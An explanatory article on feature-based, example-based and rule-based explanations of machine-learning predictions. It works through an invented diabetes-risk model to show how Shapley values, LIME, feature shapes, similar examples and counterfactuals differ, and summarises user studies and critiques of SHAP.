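# Feature-Based, Example-Based and Rule-Based Explanations of AI Predictions, and How People Combine Them

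## What are the forms of explanation, and what do people want from them?

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in a description of a case and returns a prediction about it, such as the price a house will fetch, the chance that a patient has diabetes, or the species of a bird in a photograph. Developers usually build these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. The resulting model can be accurate but opaque. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, which nobody can follow from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to give people explanations they can follow.

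A model's input consists of features, which are pieces of information about the case, such as a patient's blood sugar. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, describes how much features vary. A real estate agent describes a house by its size, location and age. In a photograph, a feature can be a single pixel, a patch of pixels that shows a car, or the abstract concept "car". An explanation can use only features that a person can interpret.

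### An invented case

Take a small model that scores the risk of diabetes. Both the model and its patient, Maria, are fictitious, and the numbers have no medical standing. The model uses three yes-or-no features: high blood sugar (S), a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more (B), and a family history of diabetes (F). Everyone starts with 10 points. High blood sugar adds 30, a BMI of 30 or more adds 20, and a family history adds 10. A patient who has both S and B gets a further 15 on top. With each letter standing for 1 if the patient has the feature and 0 if not:

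risk score = 10 + 30·S + 20·B + 10·F + 15·S·B

The model flags every patient who scores 60 or more. Three yes-or-no features allow eight profiles:

| Profile | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | no |
| F | 20 | no |
| B | 30 | no |
| B and F | 40 | no |
| S | 40 | no |
| S and F | 50 | no |
| S and B | 75 | yes |
| S, B and F | 85 | yes |

Maria has high blood sugar and a BMI of 30 or more but no family history. Her score is 10 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 75, so the model flags her.

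The model produces two outputs for Maria, a score and a flag, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. If she also had a family history, her score would be 85 but her flag would not change. The features the model receives also differ slightly from what she would type into a form. She might enter a BMI of 33, but the model receives only a 1. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) warn in a draft specification on explainability that there can be several layers of processing between what a user enters and the features a model uses.

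### Local, global and faithful explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction and answers questions like "Why did the model flag Maria?" A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour and answers questions like "What does this model treat as a sign of risk?" The formula above is a complete global explanation, but only because the model is tiny. *Methods Overview* would reserve the words "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short decision trees. Some developers use only models with a readable structure. Otherwise, the explanation has to come after the model is built, and many methods then work without looking inside it. They alter a sample of data, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and summarise what changed.

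Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation of either scope is evidence about the model only if it is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the problems that unfaithful explanations can cause. A clinician may read an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an unfaithful one can lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds. A developer looking for the source of an error may correct the wrong thing. In the United States, a lender who turns down a loan application is also legally required to send the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision.

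People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Suppose Maria read that the model flagged her because diabetes runs in her family. Many readers would believe this, but F is 0 in her case and contributed nothing to the 75 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive but miss the computations that influenced the output.

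Family history is a clear-cut error, but most explanations are partly right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any method to meet. However, measures of faithfulness can conflict. Sufficiency measures how well the model's score holds up when only the features named in an explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are deleted. If an explanation of Maria's result names blood sugar alone, keeping only blood sugar takes her score from 75 to 40, and deleting it takes her score from 75 to 30. A third measure, infidelity, compares the changes in score that an explanation's numbers predict with the changes that occur when someone perturbs the input. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these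 three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one explanation is "more faithful" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Form, algorithm and picture

*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation form as the structure of the reasoning an explanation offers, regardless of the computation behind it, its particular content, the type of data or the field of use. If Maria sees a bar chart in which the longest bar is for blood sugar, the form of the explanation is feature attribution, a list of features with a number for how much each contributed to the prediction. The bar chart is the picture used to display that list. The algorithm is the procedure that calculated the numbers, such as LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near Maria's case, or SHAP, which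 divides the prediction among the features using a method from game theory.

The same form of explanation can be displayed in different ways. For a photograph, feature attribution usually appears as a saliency map, which colours the regions that mattered. Bar charts can show feature attribution, but Jin and colleagues also suggest them for showing how a prediction varies across the categories of a single feature, such as the seasons. Algorithms do not correspond one-to-one with forms either, since variants of SHAP can produce attributions, curves for single features and maps of how two features interact.

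The algorithm still affects how faithful an explanation is to the model. According to *Methods Overview*, a counterfactual explanation (a changed case with a different outcome) directly reflects the model's raw predictions, whereas LIME and SHAP are a kind of model on top of the one they explain. The chapter therefore describes them as less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. This means that explanations of the same form can deserve different levels of trust, even if they look identical on the screen.

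Some taxonomies mix the structure of an explanation with its presentation. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, criticised an earlier taxonomy for using types of explanation and ways of presenting them interchangeably. The ISO/IEC (2025) specification lists numeric, visual, textual, structured and example-based explanations as "forms of explanation", along with interactive exploration tools. "Example-based" describes what an explanation contains, while "visual" and "textual" describe ways of showing almost any content. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, more carefully separate generation (how a method finds and selects causes), abstraction (the type of content), format (text, visuals or both) and communication (whether the user can interact with the explanation).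 Their abstraction is close to what Jin and colleagues call form. The distinction matters for experiments because a study that compares a bar chart of attributions with a paragraph of rules changes both form and format, so researchers cannot tell which one caused any difference in the results.

### Three families and eight forms

Jin and colleagues compare features to words and explanation forms to types of sentence. The same words can enter into different relations, and the relation defines the family:

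- Feature-based explanations relate features to the outcome quantitatively.
- Example-based explanations show features in the context of whole cases.
- Rule-based explanations organise features and outcomes by logic, in conditional statements.

A feature-based explanation could show Maria's high blood sugar as a number of points, an example-based one as an entry in another patient's record, and a rule-based one as a condition after the word IF.

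To find the forms in each family, the researchers collected the kinds of output that explanation algorithms produce from papers on AI, human-computer interaction and information visualisation. They dropped any that need technical background, such as images of what an artificial neuron responds to, which left eight forms. The last column below follows the definitions in *Invisible Users*, where x is the case in question, f the model, y an outcome, t a feature, a its weight, d a measure of distance and p a probability.

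| Family | Form | What the reader gets | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Feature attribution | A list of features with a number for how much each contributed | y = Σ aᵢtᵢ |
| Feature-based | Feature shape | A curve or table of how the prediction changes as one feature changes | f(tᵢ) |
| Feature-based | Feature interaction | The part of the effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects | contained in the joint effect f(tᵢ, tⱼ) |
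| Example-based | Similar example | A case with features close to those of x, whatever its prediction | the case x′ that minimises d(x′, x) |
| Example-based | Typical example, or prototype | A case that represents a predicted class well | the case x′ that maximises p(f(x′) = y) |
| Example-based | Counterfactual example | A case that differs as little as possible from x but gets a different prediction | the case x′ that minimises d(x′, x), provided that f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
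| Rule-based | Decision rule | An IF-THEN statement that links conditions on features to a prediction | IF conditions THEN prediction |
| Rule-based | Decision tree | A branching diagram in which each path from root to leaf is a rule | the same, drawn as branches |

*Invisible Users* defines feature interaction as the whole joint effect of two features. The table uses the term more narrowly, for only the part of that effect that is distinctive to interaction. In the diabetes model, this is the extra 15 points for having S and B together.

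The example-based forms look alike because each shows the reader a case, but they differ in which case they show. A similar example has to resemble the person's case and may have any prediction. A typical example has to represent its class and may look unlike the person. As a typical example for diabetes, Jin and colleagues suggest a patient with high blood sugar and an abnormal result on the hemoglobin A1C test. A counterfactual example has to resemble the person's case but receive a different prediction, such as a patient who differs only in having lower blood sugar and whom the model predicts to be healthy. Jin and colleagues also give a rule for the same task, which is in substance that if blood sugar is high and the patient is overweight, the estimated risk of diabetes is over 80%.

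The taxonomy is a working convention, and some of its categories are debatable. Counterfactuals can also take the form of a changed feature or a rule. Jin and colleagues class them as examples because a changed feature is meaningful only if the rest of the case stays constant, and an example shows the rest of the case. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat counterfactuals as a separate type. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that decision rules and decision trees carry much the same information. They list the two separately because different algorithms usually generate them and because text and diagrams look different to users. This fits poorly with a definition of form that is meant to be independent of both algorithm and visual presentation. Jin and colleagues also class rule-based explanations as global. However, *Methods Overview* counts anchors, which are rules that keep a single prediction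 from changing, as local methods, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, used anchors for its rule-based explanations.

Researchers have studied the families very unevenly, and what is known about how users in healthcare receive explanations is mostly about feature attribution. Of the 82 healthcare user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 58 presented feature importance, their term for feature attribution, and 36 of those presented nothing else. Examples appeared in 14 studies, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Sixty-nine studies used only local explanations, 4 used only global ones and 9 used both.

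### The information around an explanation

None of the eight forms makes sense in isolation. A list of contributions to Maria's score is of little use to someone who does not know the score. Jin and colleagues therefore add four kinds of contextual information, which bring their inventory to twelve items:

- input: the features the model received, here S and B present and F absent
- output: the prediction, here 75 and a flag, with its degree of certainty where the model supplies one
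- performance: how often the model is right, or how large its errors are
- dataset: which cases developers used to train and test the model, and how they collected them

Input and output information is local, meaning it concerns one prediction, while performance and dataset information concerns the model as a whole. A narrow definition of explainable AI covers only information about how the model reaches its decisions, which would exclude performance and dataset information. Jin and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the background a person needs to make sense of the decision. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also count "data-centric" explanations, which highlight aspects of the dataset, as a separate type. These appeared in 20 of the 82 studies, more than example-based or rule-based explanations did.

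### What people want explanations for

People want explanations of the same prediction for different reasons. The ISO/IEC specification mentions developers who want to find and fix bugs, users who must decide how much to rely on a system, companies that must show they comply with the law, and policy makers who need to know what explanation methods can and cannot do. Purposes also differ among people with no technical role. Jin and colleagues observe that a seller may read the explanation of a house price to find out how to raise it, while an estate agent may want to know why the model's estimate differs from the agent's own.

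An explanation goal is what a person wants the explanation for. From earlier literature, Jin and colleagues compiled eleven:

- calibrate trust, so as to rely on the model neither too much nor too little
- ensure that acting on the decision is safe
- detect bias
- examine an unexpected prediction, or one the user disagrees with
- examine an expected prediction
- differentiate similar cases, such as a benign and a malignant tumour
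- learn from the AI
- improve the predicted outcome
- communicate with other people who have a stake in the decision
- generate a report
- trade off multiple objectives, such as how well a treatment works and whether the patient will keep to it

The researchers first compiled the list from the literature, then asked 32 lay people to match the forms of explanation to goals.

Several of these goals require different information about the same prediction. To detect bias, Maria's doctor would want to know how the model treats whole groups of patients, which a local explanation of one flag cannot show. To improve the predicted outcome, Maria would look for features she can change, which excludes her family history. A faithful explanation shows what would lower her score. Whether the same change would lower her actual risk of diabetes depends on whether the model's structure matches the biology,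 and *Methods Overview* cautions that anyone who reads a model as a description of the world must assume such a match and defend that assumption.

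## What does a feature-based explanation tell you, and what does it leave out?

Maria gets 15 of her 75 points for having high blood sugar (S) and a BMI of 30 or more (B) together, so those points belong to neither feature alone. A developer who wants to break her score down by feature has to decide how to handle them. Feature attribution, feature shape and feature interaction each handle them differently, and can give readers different impressions of the same model.

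### How Shapley values divide a score

The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A Shapley value is a player's share of what a group of players earns together. For a prediction, the players are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the score and a baseline score. If the baseline is a patient with no risk factors, who scores 10, then 65 of Maria's points are left to divide among the features.

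The method moves from the baseline patient to Maria one feature at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. The rise depends on the order:

- If S comes first, the score goes from 10 to 40, a rise of 30. Adding B then takes it to 75, a rise of 35.
- If B comes first, the score goes from 10 to 30, a rise of 20. Adding S then takes it to 75, a rise of 45.

Maria has no family history of diabetes (F), and neither does the baseline patient, so adding F never changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the prediction across all orders in which the features can be added. The Shapley values are (30 + 45)/2 = 37.5 for S, (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 for B and 0 for F, which sum to 65.

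Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set T of the other features. In Maria's case, v(T) is the score when the features in T have her values and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For S, the calculation looks like this:

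| Already added (T) | v(T) | Score with S added | Rise | Weight | Rise × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 40 | 30 | 1/3 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 75 | 45 | 1/6 | 7.5 |
| F | 10 | 40 | 30 | 1/6 | 5 |
| B and F | 30 | 75 | 45 | 1/3 | 15 |

The last column sums to 37.5. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so SHAP usually estimates the values.

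The appeal of Shapley values is mostly mathematical. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that no other attribution method satisfies together. Efficiency means the contributions add up to the gap between score and baseline. Symmetry means features with the same effect in every combination get the same value. Uninformativeness means a feature with no effect in any combination gets 0. Additivity means that if one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reaches a similar uniqueness result from three other conditions: local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

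Maria's attributions don't show the interaction between S and B. The 37.5 points for S are its own 30 plus half of the shared 15, and the 27.5 for B are its own 20 plus the other half. A second model without any interaction, 10 + 37.5·S + 27.5·B + 10·F, would give Maria the same score and the same attributions, so nobody could tell from her list which model produced it. But a patient with high blood sugar alone would score 47.5 on the second model and 40 on the original.

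### LIME's local fit

The simple model that LIME fits around a case is usually a linear formula, and its weights serve as the attributions. LIME matches the formula to the scores of altered copies of the case, and copies that resemble the original count for more. In its basic form, it chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) ]²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it and π(z) is its closeness to the original case.

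Suppose the copies are the eight possible profiles, and each feature that differs from Maria's halves a profile's weight. The best fit is then roughly 3.3 + 40·S + 30·B + 10·F. This formula gives Maria 73.3 points instead of 75 because a linear formula cannot reproduce the interaction. It also gives family history a weight of 10, even though Maria has no family history. A LIME weight is the amount the score would change if the feature changed, whereas a Shapley value is a share of the score she already has.

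The weights also depend on what counts as "near". If all eight profiles count equally, S gets 37.5 and B gets 27.5, the same as their Shapley values. As the neighbourhood shrinks around Maria, the weights approach 45 and 35, the points she would lose by removing only S or only B.

### Feature shape and feature interaction

A common way to calculate a feature shape is to set the feature to a given value in every case, leave everything else alone and average the scores:

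shape of S at value s = average of f(s, B, F) over all cases

Over the eight profiles, the average is (10 + 20 + 30 + 40)/4 = 25 without high blood sugar and (40 + 50 + 75 + 85)/4 = 62.5 with it. If the model received blood sugar as a measurement, the averages would form a curve. Unlike a single attribution, the curve would show whether the risk climbs steadily or jumps at some threshold.

The shape of S rises by 37.5 points, but this is an average, and no patient's score rises by that amount. High blood sugar adds 30 points for patients with a BMI under 30 and 45 points for everyone else. Drawing a separate line for each patient would show the two groups. The average also depends on the share of patients in each group. If three quarters of them had a BMI of 30 or more, the rise would be 41.25 points.

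To isolate the interaction, subtract the separate effects from the joint one:

interaction of S and B = f(both) − f(S only) − f(B only) + f(neither) = 75 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 15

A developer could list the combination's effect separately, so Maria's explanation would show 30 for S, 20 for B and 15 for the combination. That list describes her score completely. But the list grows quickly as features are added, because 5 features form 10 pairs and 20 features form 190, not counting groups of three.

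### A score and a flag need different attributions

Maria's attributions suggest that blood sugar matters more than BMI, which is true for her score but not for the flag. The flag requires 60 points, and she would score only 30 without high blood sugar and 40 without high BMI, so removing either one cancels it. If we apply the Shapley calculation to the flag itself, counting 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged, S and B get 0.5 each.

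A reader therefore learns little about a decision from a list of contributions to a score unless they also know the threshold and how the features combine. This is true even of a careful reader who doesn't mistake the contributions for causes of diabetes.

### The choice of baseline

Every Shapley value is relative to a baseline, and there is rarely one obvious choice. Here are three for Maria:

| Baseline | Baseline score | S | B | F |
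|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with no risk factors | 10 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| The average of all eight profiles | 43.75 | 20.625 | 15.625 | −5 |
| A patient with high blood sugar only | 40 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

In each row, the baseline and the contributions add up to 75. All three rows are correct, but each compares Maria with a different baseline. Having no family history lowers her prediction relative to an average patient's, so F gets −5. Her blood sugar contributes 0 when the baseline is someone who has high blood sugar and no other risk factor. If an attribution chart doesn't state its baseline, the reader has to guess what the prediction is being compared with.

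*Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that a classifier needs a value for every feature, so SHAP cannot leave some out and instead normally averages the model's output over possible values of the missing ones. In practice, the software draws those values from a background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset changes the quantity SHAP is estimating. Two clinics that each use their own patients as the background dataset could run the same model on Maria and get different attributions without either making a mistake.

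Correlated features make the choice harder. The interventional version of the method ignores the known features when it fills in missing ones, so it may score very rare kinds of patients, such as people with a high BMI and a small waist. The observational version fills in only values that fit the known ones. But if S and B always occurred together in the data, knowing one would reveal the other, and the observational version would give them equal credit even though the formula awards more points for S. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that fixing such problems adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. They also doubted that Shapley values suit people's goals for explanations.

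### Can Shapley values mislead about what matters?

Researchers who explain predictions with formal logic make a harsher criticism. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. For Maria's flag, S and B are relevant and F is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that an irrelevant feature should get no credit and a relevant one should get some, and they show that Shapley values can violate both requirements.

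Létoffé and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the case to explain, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The first feature alone determines the output here, because the output is 1 whenever that feature is 1. Yet its Shapley value is 0, because two changes cancel. The average of all four outputs is 0.75, and fixing the first feature at 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second feature is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first at 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The second feature has a Shapley value of 0.25, even though it doesn't affect the output when the first is 1.

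How often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one depends on whether one counts functions or cases. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. This happened in at least one case in 61.7% of the functions, but there was only about one occurrence for every ten cases. An irrelevant feature had the highest value in 1.9% of the functions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging ripeness. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for the diagnostic tree and about 17% for the other.

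The critique has had a mixed reception. The machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of Marques-Silva and Huang's paper. Huang and Marques-Silva respond to several objections. One is that they should have tried other baselines. They reply that baselines produced even more problems in their initial experiments. A deeper objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error. They answer that irrelevant features also play no part in the smallest changes that would flip a prediction, and that they cannot see how to interpret a high value for such a feature without misleading people.

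This answer seems too quick. Suppose a patient has high blood sugar but a BMI under 30, so Maria's model doesn't flag them. The low BMI alone guarantees that outcome, so blood sugar is irrelevant by the logical definition. Yet its Shapley value for the flag, calculated by averaging over the eight profiles, is 0.125, because knowing only that a patient has high blood sugar raises the chance of a flag from a quarter to a half. A doctor could reasonably want to know that high blood sugar made a flag more likely, even though the low BMI ruled it out. The critics' two-feature example is stronger, because a list that gives 0 to the feature that settled the prediction would badly serve anyone trying to identify that feature.

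Other defenders of SHAP, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge its limitations but point to its effectiveness, its contributions to discoveries in science and business, and the more than 34,000 citations its founding paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour.

The critics still use Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. The critics' own tool, nuSHAP, sets v to 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For Maria's flag, this gives S and B 0.5 each and F 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings of SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets and reported essentially no correlation. The averages vary more than that summary suggests, from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for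 a dataset of iris flowers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison shows that the two definitions often disagree in practice, but Létoffé and colleagues did not test which ranking serves people better.

### What people learn from attributions

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people interpret attributions of tabular data. They used forward simulation, a test in which a person predicts the model's output for a case. The 335 online participants saw cases from one of three datasets, on wine quality, forest type or income, with five features and two possible labels. One group got no explanations. A second saw importance bars, which showed only the size of supporting contributions, and a third saw attribution bars, which also showed the label each feature favoured. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then took tests with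 and without the bars. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Explanation in practice and test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, visible in the test | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Attribution, hidden in the test | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance, visible in the test | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Importance, hidden in the test | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
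| None | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Visible attributions helped on every dataset, perhaps because people can add them up. In an earlier study where 20 students thought aloud, everyone who saw attribution bars did this roughly, often looking only at the longest bars. Adding works because attributions sum, exactly or approximately, to the model's output, so a reader can recover the prediction without knowing how the model uses the features. On the forest data, accuracy fell from 94.7% with the bars to 56.6% without them, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues describe a general trend of lasting learning, but when they tested each dataset separately, only one of the six comparisons with the no-explanation group was significant, the one for importance bars on the wine data.

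Importance bars led to less consistent reasoning. Some students worked out a direction for each bar from earlier cases and added them up. Others recalled cases with similar values on the most important features. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. To estimate how common each strategy was online, the researchers fitted CoAX, their computer model of these strategies, to the participants' answers. When importance bars were visible, a strategy that ignored the explanation was the best match in 22% to 35% of sessions.

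The attributions in that experiment came directly from SHAP or LIME. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead controlled how correct the explanations were. Its 200 participants looked at curves that each contained a peak or a valley among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether it contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted part of the curve. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

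Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. More correct attributions can therefore improve readers' understanding, but not every gain in correctness does. The experiment tested only one kind of error, a highlight in slightly the wrong place. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

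Even the fully correct heatmaps left many participants close to guessing. These heatmaps highlight a region but don't show what about it matters, so participants had to work out the peak-or-valley rule themselves. In the fully correct group, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Participants also often misjudged their own understanding. In the 70% and 55% groups, accuracy was close to chance, yet around four in ten people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

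## What does an example-based explanation tell you, and what does it leave out?

An algorithm that explains a prediction with whole cases either picks them from a dataset or constructs them. Each of the three example forms comes from a different search. In the table, x is again the case to explain, x′ is a candidate, f is the model, d is a distance, and p is the probability of a class y.

| Form | Search | Do its features match those of x? | Does its prediction match that of x? |
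|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example | minimise d(x′, x) | As closely as possible | Sometimes |
| Typical example | maximise p(f(x′) = y) | Not necessarily | Only if y is the class predicted for x |
| Counterfactual example | minimise d(x′, x), provided that f(x′) ≠ f(x) | As closely as possible | Never |

In this basic version, finding a similar example requires only a distance measure, not the model. Finding a typical example requires only the model, and finding a counterfactual requires both.

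### Maria's nearest cases

Let the distance between two profiles be the number of features on which they differ. Patients with exactly Maria's profile are at distance 0 and would teach her nothing new. Three profiles are at distance 1:

| Profile | Difference from Maria | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, B and F | Has a family history | 85 | yes |
| S | BMI under 30 | 40 | no |
| B | No high blood sugar | 30 | no |

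Two of her three similar cases therefore don't match her prediction, and those two are also her counterfactual examples. If a higher score means a higher probability of a flag, the typical flagged case is the patient with S, B and F.

That patient can also serve as a semi-factual, which *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), defines as the case that differs most from the original while keeping the same prediction. Maria could read it as "Even if you also had a family history, the model would still flag you." The same record is a similar example, a typical example and a semi-factual, so she needs a label to know which one she is being shown. The label matters because, according to psychological research cited in the survey, counterfactuals strengthen the causal link people see between two things, while semi-factuals weaken it.

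Poché and colleagues also warn that a similar example with a different prediction confuses people, who expect a similar case to support the model's decision. Labeling the disagreeing cases as counterfactuals is a clearer solution than removing them. If a developer removed them, Maria would see only the patient with all three risk factors, and she would not learn that a single change cancels her flag.

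Researchers also disagree about what makes a case typical. The search in the table finds the case the model classifies most confidently, which is often an extreme one. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), a position paper on prototypes for tabular data, instead describes prototypes as central representatives of a class. One way to find a central case is to choose the class member with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose a clinic has 100 flagged patients, 90 with S and B and 10 with S, B and F. The total distance is 10 from a patient with S and B but 90 from a patient with all three. The central case has Maria's profile, whereas the case with the highest score has a family history she lacks. Lay people sometimes mistake typical examples for similar ones, so if Maria saw the highest-scoring case, she might wrongly conclude that the model treated her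 as having a family history too.

### How the distance measure decides what is similar

Counting differences is easy with three yes-or-no features, but measurements are harder to compare. Suppose one patient has Maria's BMI but a blood sugar level 18 mg/dL lower, and another has her blood sugar level but a BMI 5 points lower. By the raw numbers, the second patient is closer. But many countries measure blood sugar in mmol/L, where the same gap is only 1, which makes the first patient closer. Developers usually rescale features to remove the effect of units, but choosing a scale still means deciding how much each feature should count.

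A distance between inputs also reflects the data more than the model. Poché and colleagues describe two ways to make it reflect the model more. One is to weight each feature by its importance to the model. With the weights 30, 20 and 10 from Maria's formula, the patient with S, B and F is at distance 10, the patient with S alone at 20 and the patient with B alone at 30. This breaks the tie between Maria's counterfactuals and makes the patient with S alone her nearest counterfactual.

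The other way is to measure distance inside the model. Maria's model has no inner layers, but the gap between two scores can illustrate the idea. By that measure, the second-closest profile is S and F, which scores 50, 25 points from hers, even though it differs from hers on two features. In a neural network, developers can compare the activations of a hidden layer, which are the network's internal description of each case. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traces this method to a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues.

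Some similarity measures work much better than others. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied three minimal tests to several of them. A measure's ranking of cases should change when the model's parameters are randomised, and its top match should belong to the same class and subclass as the case being explained. Some measures did so poorly on the class tests that the paper advises against using them. The best measure compared gradients, which describe how training on each case would change the model's parameters.

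A similarity measure that suits the model can still confuse the reader. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that colour makes them similar when the model relies on shape. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why it counts as similar.

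### How constraints shape counterfactuals

The closest case with a different prediction may be impossible in real life, like Karolczak and Stefanowski's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. Choosing only from real cases avoids this, but the nearest one with a different prediction may differ in many features at once. Poché and colleagues list six properties that a counterfactual should have: it should be plausible, get a different prediction, change few features, stay close to the original, change only what the user can change and, if there are several, differ from the others. A search usually has to trade some of these properties off against each other.

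Counterfactual explanations often hold some features fixed, as they must with Maria's family history. If her doctor also treats her blood sugar as fixed, the only counterfactual left is the patient with S alone. If her BMI is fixed as well, no counterfactual exists. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a 17-participant study of explanations for smart environments, included a similar scene, in which nobody could change any of the relevant conditions. The counterfactual explanation for that scene differed from an ordinary causal one only in its wording.

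Another constraint limits the range of a feature. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, generated counterfactuals for a model of Dutch house prices, each showing what would lower the predicted price by €50,000. They held the postcode, energy efficiency and monument status fixed, and required at least one bathroom, at least 30 square metres of living area and a construction year no later than 2024. These limits keep the houses realistic, but they still allow changes an owner couldn't make, such as a different construction year.

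Distance is also a poor measure of effort. Maria's model counts getting below a BMI of 30 as one change, whether a patient starts at 31 or 45. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that the closest counterfactual may not be the one a user prefers, because users and designers may disagree about how hard a change is. Their model of how people weigh this difficulty predicted which counterfactual a user would prefer with 84.37% accuracy.

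### What the cases leave unsaid

Suppose Maria sees her own flag and the flags of her three nearest profiles, but no scores. She might guess, correctly, that the model flags anyone with both S and B. But she could equally guess that it flags anyone with at least two risk factors. Both rules fit all four cases, but they give different predictions for patients with only S and F or only B and F, and she hasn't seen any of those patients.

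She doesn't know whether the model flags the other four of the eight profiles, so 2⁴ = 16 flagging rules fit what she knows. If she assumes that adding a risk factor never cancels a flag, five remain. One of the five flags everyone with a family history, which fits her explanation because the only patient in it with a family history was flagged. In the actual model, a family history is neither enough for a flag nor necessary for one.

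A reason that holds for every case in a sample may fail for the model as a whole, and a few hand-picked examples are a very small sample. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present. Someone who sees only the cases (0, 0) and (0, 1) could conclude that a 0 in the second position guarantees an output of 0, but the model outputs 1 for (1, 0).

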